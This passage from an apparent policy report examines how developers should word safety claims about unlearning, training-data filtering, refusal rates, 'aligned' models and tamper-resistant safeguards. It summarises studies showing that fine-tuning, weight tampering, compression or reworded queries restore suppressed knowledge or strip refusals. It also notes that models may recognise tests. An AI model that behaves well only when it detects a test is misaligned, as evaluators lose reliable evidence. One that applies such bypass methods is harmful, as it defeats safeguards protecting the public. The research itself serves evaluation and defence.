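They also checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge that was certainly there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The model's score on the birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, but the first half was unchanged and must still have contained them. Retraining on some of the birthdays brought the score on the others back to 83%.

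The most direct way to tell whether an unlearned model retained knowledge or reconstructed it during retraining is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the material. Any gain in the second model must come from the retraining data or from working things out. Suppose its score rises from 28% to 33%, while the unlearned model's score rises from 30% to 62%. Reconstruction might then account for about five of the unlearned model's 32 points, and the other 27 would have to come from knowledge that survived.

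A comparison model of this kind for real knowledge about pathogens would require a second pretraining run without the relevant texts, which few developers will pay for just to check an unlearning method. Invented facts are a cheap alternative because no existing model has been trained on them. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on their invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so training on some of the birthdays revealed very little about the others.

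However, a model has to learn invented facts by fine-tuning before it can unlearn them, and facts learned this way seem easier to remove. On the invented birthdays, two of the three methods had a recovery rate below 35%. A developer who tests only on such facts is therefore likely to overestimate how well a method works, and should not claim the same result for what the model learned in pretraining.

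Passing the unrelated-data test does not prove that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger expect that a method which hid each fact in a separate part of the model could pass their test while leaving every fact in place. Failing the test is more informative, because a high recovery fraction, after a fair comparison, is strong evidence that the knowledge was never removed.

### Eight methods under eleven attacks

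The cases so far might not be typical. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. It applied eight unlearning methods to one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology, and then tested the results against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six, called tampering attacks, changed the model's weights or internal activity.

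The table shows the WMDP biology score before any attack and after the most successful attack of each type. The last column shows a conversation score, out of 1, before any attack.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
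| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Che and colleagues also rated each method before the attacks, on a scale where 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the dangerous questions and has lost nothing else. Representation rerouting scored highest, at 0.96, which looks close to perfect removal. Tampering then raised the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions from 26% to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

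TAR was the most resistant, at 36%, but its conversation score of 0.12 suggests that the model could barely form a sentence, which makes it weak evidence that knowledge can be removed selectively.

Some of the tampering attacks used text from the forget set, so part of the recovery in the fourth column may be knowledge that the attacks taught the model. The column is therefore a good guide to what an attacker could achieve, but a weaker guide to what the weights still contained. It would be wrong to convert these figures to recovery fractions and compare them with the 0.92 for RMU, which came from ten examples without hazardous content.

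The methods held up much better against prompt attacks, which raised the scores of five of the eight by two points or fewer. Based on these figures, a company that offered such a model through its own servers could fairly report that it had suppressed the knowledge against five named kinds of prompt attack. But the results depend on which attacks are used. RMU reached 34% in the table, but when Łucki and colleagues designed a prompt attack specifically against it, their RMU model reached 53.9%. The two teams used different base models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to ask whether an attack was adapted to the method.

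Image generators have the same problem. Developers of "concept erasure" methods try to stop a model from producing a particular subject or style. Łucki and colleagues cite a re-test by Sharma and colleagues, who found that the most prominent methods only separated the concept from the prompts that named it and left it in the model. "No longer draws this character when a prompt names it" would be a more accurate description of that result than "erased".

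Ordinary users can also undo unlearning without meaning to. People often compress a downloaded model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper computer. Che and colleagues cite work showing that unlearning can be brittle under this kind of compression. Compression might also restore behavior that a developer removed. The company Perplexity presented R1 1776, its retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, as free of censorship. A test of the full-precision weights could support that claim only for those weights. The compressed copies that many people run would need their own test.

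None of this shows that removal after training is impossible. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on methods that resist relearning and on whether unlearned models are honest about what they know. A developer who uses a newer method should not be judged by RMU's failures, but still needs results for that method from the kinds of tests RMU failed.

### What each grade of evidence allows

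Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone proposing a method state whether it is meant to remove information or make it harder to access. Model cards could include the same distinction, with wording that depends on how extensive the testing was.

| Evidence | Wording it allows |
|---|---|
| A lower score on one test, with the weights as released | "The score on these questions fell from 64% to 30%. Guessing scores 25%." |
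| The score also stays low in other formats and languages, and under prompts designed against the method | "We suppressed answers on this subject. The best of the prompt attacks we tried raised the score to 33%." |
| The score also stays low after retraining on unrelated data, and no higher than that of a never-trained model after the same retraining | "In these tests we found no sign that the knowledge remains in the weights." |
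| The developer deleted identified documents and trained a new model from scratch | "We removed these documents from the training data." |

No row supports the claim "the model cannot produce this information". Even in the last row, "removed" refers to documents, and a model may learn the same facts from other documents or receive them from a user.

"Unlearning" is harder to avoid because it is the established name for the methods. The word is fine in a technical report that describes the results. But in a launch post, readers who don't know the methods will take "we unlearned bioweapons knowledge" to mean that the knowledge is gone. "We applied an unlearning method" is better, if the next sentence gives the result.

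Suppression can be useful, and developers can reasonably claim it. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Suppression may achieve that for a hosted model, where users can only send prompts and the company can watch for repeated attempts. For an open-weight model, developers should state alongside the claim how much effort it takes to reverse the suppression. A card for the published RMU model could say: "This model's accuracy on 1,273 questions about dangerous biology is 29.9%, down from 64.4%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of general biology brings it back to 61.6%."

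## Claims that dangerous material was kept out of training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Before training, a developer has a simpler option called data filtering, which means leaving dangerous documents out of the training data. Developers usually claim something like "we filtered hazardous content from the training data". Even when this is true, the model can still have learned the hazardous content, and a model that never learned it may still be able to help someone use it.

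### Filtered, ignorant and unable to help

"We removed these documents" is a claim about a dataset, so it needs different evidence from a claim about what the model knows or can help with.

CommonCanvas, the image generator that Bogen and colleagues use as an example, could learn what Mickey Mouse looks like from personal photographs because its developers had sorted the training pictures by license rather than content. A biology filter would have the same weakness if it removed research papers but kept news reports and lecture notes on the same subject.

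Filtering by license may still have had some effect. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares a small version of CommonCanvas with Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator trained on pictures from across the web. Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognizable Elsa from *Frozen*, and CommonCanvas did not. A few selected pictures cannot show how often either model copies a character, but they are consistent with filtering making some outputs rarer without ruling them out.

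Language models can also learn from short passages within documents about other things. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter that removed every French document would have kept those English ones.

A model trained without dangerous material can still help a user who pastes a paper that was left out of training into the prompt and asks for an explanation in plain language.

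### How a filter works and where it goes wrong

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a safety filter. In this project of the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the researchers wanted a model with little knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice test that many unlearning researchers use.

They started with papers that experts had already labeled as close to dangerous knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and the team kept the roughly 6,000 terms that were much rarer in ordinary biology. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms, some 410 million web documents in the main stage. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went into the training set without further checks.

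The remaining documents could go to a classifier, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples to estimate whether a document belonged to the target subject. The classifier rejected documents that scored above a chosen threshold and returned the others to the training set. This review was automatic because people could not read tens of millions of documents, so human judgment affected it mainly through the labels. The team then trained new models from scratch on the filtered data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

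A filter can miss documents it should remove and remove harmless ones. On labeled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the targets. It would probably catch a smaller share on the web as a whole, because most of the test documents were scientific papers or machine-written variations on them. If 1% of the 410 million documents were targets, a 2% miss rate would let through about 82,000 of them.

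The list also flagged many harmless documents, and only 44% to 58% of those it flagged were targets, depending on the test set. The share was presumably much lower on the web, where targets are rarer than in the test sets. Alone, the list removed 8.42% of the web documents. This fell to 0.94% when the team added the classifier and set it to reject only documents it rated more likely than not to be targets.

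A stricter threshold reduces the misses but removes more ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford found a better trade-off by filtering tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes, instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their token-filtered models kept more biology. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

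### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of selected text with more science in it. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any consistent difference in their scores should come from the filtering. Developers who release only a filtered model cannot make that comparison.

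The "strong" filter, which used only the keyword list, removed 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

The team also found that WMDP was a poor measure of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, and three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. The team therefore used the other 868 questions. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, they left out the list of options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on every test in the table.

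| Model | 868 questions, options listed | 1,076 questions, options not listed | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Without the answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but with them they still scored about ten points above chance. They may have used tricks that work on any multiple-choice test, or retained some of the knowledge. The abstract's claim that the filtered models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge" fits the result without the options better than the result with them. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same filter would work on a stronger model. Casper and colleagues note that models that learn more from each example might need more extensive filtering.

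Fine-tuning the filtered models on general encyclopedia text, the test that had exposed the weakness of unlearning, did not raise their scores on the biology questions. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the dangerous subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the fine-tuning papers came from the same collection as the test questions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a web article about the project, reports that every model improved but the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

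EleutherAI uses "tamper-resistant" in the paper's title to mean only that the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered model after tampering, not that it keeps its original low score. It distinguishes this resistance from robustness, and does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

The main limit that O'Brien and colleagues report is that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

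O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply for an expert, but a novice who can't follow the paper might get much more from a model that explains it.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training. They expect finding good data to be harder for an attacker, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

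In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable data. They base this on the running time of the original attack. The filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after that attack, so a full reversal might cost more, but probably not enough to deter anyone who had the data.

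They also ran their own experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering was "moderately effective" at making the models worse on viruses, and more so in larger models. But the largest model recovered after about $80 of fine-tuning on the kinds of proteins they had removed.

The amount of fine-tuning needed also depends on what the testers measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. After only 0.1 million tokens of medical fine-tuning, the model predicted medical research text as well as an unfiltered model did. That is a 3,000th of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. But predicting the next words of a medical article is a different task from answering questions about dangerous biology, and the models and filters also differed.

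Glarou and Jaggi then added a second measure, training the model against medical text at intervals during pretraining. This raised the required fine-tuning to 2.1 million tokens. "Twenty times more resistant than filtering alone" would be accurate, but readers would also need to know that two million tokens is still very little.

At least one team has re-tested the Deep Ignorance models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the filtered model's advantage could shrink or reverse in a short attack of a different kind. The team ran each version of the attack three times and limited this conclusion to those runs. The filtered model could have learned the material during the attack, so the result doesn't show that it had kept the knowledge. Even so, developers should present "10,000 steps" as the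 result of one set of attacks, not as a general property of filtered models.

### When filtering makes little difference

OpenAI also filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

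Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, whose biology training data had been filtered, with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. They concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. But the comparison was designed around the halved datasets, so it is weak evidence about the hazard filters. Halving a dataset is also a mild measure, because a fact that appears in many papers will probably still appear in the remaining half. And the two models may have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. Still, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous biology, and the Deep Ignorance team could say the same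 of its models, so a reader could not tell from that claim alone which model had become measurably more ignorant.

How well filtering works depends on what is removed as well as how. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data.

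They suspect the difference lies in how much precise information a behavior requires. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, but it is much less likely to guess the details of a laboratory procedure. A model may also need some familiarity with abuse to learn to avoid it. This doesn't seem to be true of technical knowledge, because Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't settle how to handle subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

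### What a model card should disclose

O'Brien and colleagues cite several large developers that mention filtering their pretraining data, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but found that none gave precise details of what it had filtered, how much it had filtered, or how it had judged the result.

A card that claims filtering should name the target subject and give the share of documents or tokens removed at each stage of training. It should estimate how many target documents the filter missed and describe the documents and languages used for that estimate. It should also compare the model with an unfiltered one. For the strong filter in Deep Ignorance, the card could say:

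"We removed 8.4% of documents from the first stage of training and 9.4% from the second because they contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. On labeled test documents, mostly scientific papers and variations on them, the filter missed 2% of the documents it was meant to catch, and roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. On 1,076 biology questions, the filtered model scores 24%, compared with 36% for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data and 25% for guessing. When we supply a text containing the answer, the filtered model does nearly as well as the unfiltered one."

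Training an unfiltered model for comparison is the expensive part of testing the effect of filtering. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining for Deep Ignorance, and a second training run of a leading model would cost far more. A developer could instead compare small filtered and unfiltered models, but would have to disclose this in the model card because the effect of filtering changes with model size. A developer who skips the comparison can still write "we filtered these documents" but has little basis for writing "filtering made the model safer".

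One objection is that publishing so much detail could help the people the filter is meant to stop. A full keyword list could show them which subjects experts worry about most, and the removed documents would be a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning. If getting good data is the main obstacle to reversing a filter, publishing those documents would remove it. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they filtered out, even though these concerned only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

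The objection is much weaker against the figures in the sample card. Knowing that a filter removed 8.4% of documents and missed 2% of its targets doesn't help anyone find a dangerous paper. The objection has more force against details such as a specific dangerous topic that the filter handles badly. A developer could give those details to a government institute or an outside auditor and say so on the card.

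## Claims that a model is aligned or refuses harmful requests

Data filtering limits what a model learns, but most of the safety training that developers describe comes later and changes how the model behaves. Developers often say that the resulting model is "aligned" or "refuses harmful requests". A tester can observe a refusal, whereas "aligned" has several meanings, and a model can fit only some of them.

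### Four meanings of "aligned"

| What "aligned" can mean | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Trained on human preferences | A description of the training |
| Declines harmful requests in a test | The requests, how many there were and how many the model answered |
| Shares its developer's aims | Evidence that the model pursues those aims even when it could get away with something else |
| Safe to deploy | Tests of the whole product in the setting where people will use it |

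"Trained on human preferences" describes how the developer trained the model, not how the model behaves. If the people rating a model's answers prefer flattering ones, the training will reward flattery. A perfect refusal rate on harmful requests can also mislead, because the model may refuse almost all requests, including harmless ones.

AI safety researchers usually call a model "aligned" when it shares its developer's aims. This is the hardest sense of the word to support, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognized the test. Bengio and colleagues report that this is happening more often. This sense also leaves open whether the developer's aims are the right ones. A programmer whose software strips refusals from models complained to NPR, in the story that Michigan Public carried, that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable.

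Even a model that shares all its developer's aims can get a drug dose wrong, so "safe to deploy" needs evidence of its own.

### How Meta used the word

Meta's reports on its Llama models use "align" in more than one of these senses. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states in its model card that the chat versions were fine-tuned with human feedback "to align to human preferences for helpfulness and safety", which describes the training and its purpose. But the paper also treats such training as a reason to believe that models are more usable and safer when it states that the makers of hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT fine-tune them heavily to align with human preferences, "which greatly enhances their usability and safety".

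The evidence about refusals came from human raters, who graded the chat models' answers to 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations, all designed to provoke bad answers. Three people graded each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it one of the two lowest grades. The 34-billion-parameter version had a violation rate of about 4%.

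Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that they had run this test only in English and that their content standards were probably biased in favor of their own models. They also delayed releasing the 34-billion-parameter version because they had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

It is harder to justify their statement that they had made efforts to tune the models to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and "diminish any capabilities they might have offered" for such uses. A low violation rate is evidence that a model avoids a topic, but not that it has become less capable.

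Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says "We align the model with human feedback in several rounds", which again describes training. Its safety section describes training the model "to align to specific safety policies". This use is closer to the second meaning in the table, with Meta's own policies as the standard.

The tests for Llama 3 were more extensive, with over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Meta also tested whether the model helped people plan cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and found no significant benefit over internet access alone. But it kept the safety prompts private and did not name the competing models in its comparisons, so outsiders could not reproduce the figures, as Meta acknowledged.

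### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that a model declines. Meta instead reports a violation rate, the share of answers that break a safety policy. The two rates do not always add up to 100%. For example, red-teamers working on early versions of Llama 2 got replies that called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it, which someone who read only the first line would have recorded as refusals.

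Testers commonly use another model to judge answers because tests often involve thousands of them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one automatic judge for harmful content and another for compliance. In earlier experiments, the compliance judge's agreement with human annotators was 81% on a scale that discounts agreement by chance. Some of the fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which are neither refusals nor much help with a harmful request, and this made the safety judgments unreliable.

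An overall rate can hide large differences between topics. In one set of results in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 had a violation rate of 20% for hate and discrimination and 41% for misinformation. A developer could therefore change the overall rate just by changing the mix of prompts.

A refusal rate for harmful requests also doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless ones. Touvron and colleagues admitted that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far". For Llama 3, Meta measured false refusals with borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. When Meta added its filter, Llama Guard 3, to both the input and the output of the largest model, violations in English fell by 86%, but false refusals roughly doubled. Reporting only the drop in violations would make the filter seem to have no drawback.

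A model that refuses harmful requests in one setting may not refuse them in another. Meta found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for health-care robots. The 17 Llama models had an average violation rate of 80.7%, and none was below 60%. These results don't contradict Meta's figures, which are for chat. They do support the advice from Touvron and colleagues that developers run safety tests for their own applications.

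### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests and it declines them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher because the test may have missed failures by chance.

If the model fails on a fraction p of all requests of this kind, and the 300 requests are an independent random sample of them, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

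(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model has no failures on 300 test requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With any higher rate, a test of 300 requests would show no failures less than one time in 20. For any test with no failures, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. A perfect score on 50 requests is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, and a developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 requests without a failure.

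The calculation is similar when there are a few failures. In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), three annotators read six models' answers to 939 risky prompts and found three harmful answers from Llama 2, a rate of 0.3% with an upper bound of about 0.8%. In all three, the model talked too much like a human, which might lead people to rely on it too heavily. For someone worried about weapons, the kind of failure matters at least as much as the number of failures.

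The requests must also be independent. If the developer wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the model may treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent requests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

Small tests are also unreliable for ranking models. According to Mistral's chart, the company's Large 4 refused 97% of malicious cyber requests and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94%. If each rate came from a separate sample of 300 requests, the margin of error on the three-point gap would be about 3.3 points, so the two models might refuse equally often. With 1,000 requests each, the margin would be about 1.8 points, and the gap would probably be real.

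None of these bounds applies to requests that an attacker chooses. The 1% figure is for requests like the ones in the sample, but an attacker looks for different ones and keeps those that work. The model could pass the 300-request test and still fail every time on some wording that the developer never tried, and testing more requests of the same kind would not reveal this.

An attacker who uses no special wording can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If the model fails to refuse 0.3% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

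Touvron and colleagues measured how many successful prompts each red-teamer found per hour, which is more useful for this purpose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining, so the average time to find a successful prompt rose from about half an hour to more than two hours. Developers could report this measure alongside a refusal rate, although it covers only people who type prompts and don't change the weights.

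### When the model or its use changes

In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. A later paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, reports that ordinary fine-tuning made some models give unsafe answers to questions they had previously answered safely. The training data in its experiments included general instructions and school mathematics problems. Such findings contradict a claim that refusals survive fine-tuning, but not a refusal rate measured on the model as released.

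Removing safeguards deliberately is faster and more thorough. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times in May, describes tests by the FT and the AI safety group Alice. The FT removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. These examples show that the refusals could fail, but the article doesn't report how often they did.

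Google replied that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". It said it puts its open models through "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before release, partly to help prevent results like these. The tests by the FT and Alice don't contradict Google's statement that it ran evaluations, but they cast doubt on how much the evaluations can prevent. Measuring how often the original Gemma 3 refuses does nothing to prevent misuse of a copy that no longer refuses. Measuring what the model can do without its refusals might help, if Google were prepared to withhold a model that could do too much harm.

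Meta gave the FT no comment. According to someone close to the company, Meta tests what its open models can do before releasing them, and holds back any version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Removing the refusals from Llama 3.3 doesn't prove that Meta misjudged the model's capabilities. It would be a serious problem only if Meta had counted the refusals as a mitigation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which covers the earlier Llama 3.1, had warned that malicious developers might find new ways around the safeguards.

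Refusals can also fail when nobody has altered the model. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

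The institutes' finding and the 94% refusal rate in Mistral's chart come from different kinds of test. The benchmarks behind the chart consist of malicious requests, while the institutes gave the model a job to carry out over many steps. Some of that work may also have looked legitimate, because security professionals develop exploits to test their own systems. The finding would contradict the claim "Kimi K3 refuses to help with cyberattacks", but not a refusal rate for three named benchmarks. The institutes did not cite any claim by Moonshot that the safeguards would block this kind of work.

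The widest gap so far is for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a post for FAR.AI, that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they queried it differently. Both figures are refusal results, and a developer could have published the first in good faith.

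Moonshot's main safety claim for K3.1 Pro was that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking capabilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the launch post unusually frank about how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. FAR.AI's figures don't contradict Moonshot's claim, since a model can be willing to help with an attack and still be worse at it than before. Testing the claim would require comparing the model's exploits with those of a version that Moonshot had not weakened. The 99.4% figure makes the claim more important, because users who get past the refusals will get whatever ability is left.

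### Why refusals are still worth reporting

Refusal training is still useful. Most people who use a chatbot ask for things directly and don't alter its weights, so the 0.3% figure is the relevant one for them. The training also makes a measurable difference under these conditions. In *Do-Not-Answer*, the number of harmful answers to the same 939 prompts ranged from 3 for Llama 2 to 85 for the Chinese model ChatGLM2.

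A refusal may matter most to someone who has not yet decided to act, because a model that declines at least doesn't encourage them. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, told NPR that he worried less about the information that altered models provide than about their encouragement. Some of these models cheerfully praised a user's plan for a bomb, which could move an isolated person closer to violence.

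Safety features offer less protection than they used to because misuse takes less determination. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that removing them used to take a more informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for the average person. People can also download a model that someone else has already altered. Altered models have legitimate uses too. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

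A developer has good reason to publish a refusal rate, as long as readers can tell that it describes ordinary use of the original model.

### Wording that matches the test

"The model refuses harmful requests" is in the present tense and has no limits, so it reads as a promise about every request that anyone will ever make. "The model refused" reports something that happened. A model card could say:

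"In November 2026 we sent the released weights 300 direct requests in English for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, once each, with no filter. The model refused all of them, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is about 1%. It also refused 12 of 200 harmless questions on the same subjects. When our red team chose its own wording, the model complied with most of the requests. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals in minutes."

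A marketing department would want to cut the last two sentences, but without them an official could easily mistake the 1% for the chance that an attacker succeeds.

"Aligned" needs more care because readers interpret it differently. A customer may take "our aligned model" to mean that the product is safe to deploy, and a safety researcher may take it to mean that the model shares its developer's aims, even if the developer only trained it on human ratings. Depending on the intended meaning, a developer can instead write "trained on human ratings of its answers", give the refusal result, or name the uses for which it tested the product. For shared aims, a developer can usually say only that certain tests found no sign of the model working against its instructions.

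There is a case for keeping the word "alignment", which is the established name of a research field and of a stage of training. Technical reports would be awkward to write without it. "We align the model with human feedback" is acceptable because it describes what Meta did and what it used. The adjective alone, as in "an aligned model", gives no such information, and a developer who can't say what the model is aligned with, and how anyone checked, should leave the adjective out.

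## Claims that safeguards resist tampering

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually train its refusals away in minutes, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. They call the results "tamper-resistant", "durable" or "immunized". Tamper resistance is relative to a stated attacker, but these terms suggest that it is a property of the model alone. A safeguard that defeats a student with one graphics card and an afternoon may not delay a company with a data center.

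### What the attacker can afford

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, who developed the safeguard RepNoise, build the attacker's budget into their definition. They take a score g for how harmful a model's answers are and a threshold φ that the defender chooses. An attack succeeds when the attacker has fine-tuned the model for enough steps, t, that

g(model after t steps) > φ

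A defense works if making the model harmful takes more training steps than the attacker can run. To count as "immunized", a model must also stay useful, resist harmful examples that its developers did not train it on, and still be able to learn harmless tasks.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed the safeguard TAR, describe the attacker's budget as "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". They exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. This is a sensible upper limit, but it is far above 500 steps. Even 1% of the compute used to pretrain a small model such as Llama 2 7B would be enough for far more steps.

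The developer also has to state what the model can still do. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a safeguard very hard to remove but would also make the model useless.

Every unit for measuring the attacker's budget leaves something out.

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Steps | How many examples the model processes in each step |
| Examples | How long they are and how often the attacker repeats them |
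| Tokens | How relevant the text is to what the attacker wants |
| Money for computing | The cost of finding data and working out a method |
| Time | How much hardware the attacker has |
| Skill | Whether someone more skilled has already shared an altered copy |

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 9,000 harmful examples, passing through the set three times. The amount of training can be reported as 9,000 examples, 27,000 readings of an example or 3,375 steps.

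An official can't tell from any of these numbers how long the safeguard would hold. If, for illustration, each step takes half a second on a rented machine costing $20 an hour, a safeguard that "resists 5,000 steps" has resisted about 42 minutes of computing, which costs about $14. Casper and colleagues, whose own estimate is similar, add that it is unclear whether getting the training data is a real obstacle. If it is, the computing bill understates the difficulty, because an attacker might need weeks to collect text for a run that takes less than an hour.

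### How TAR and RepNoise work

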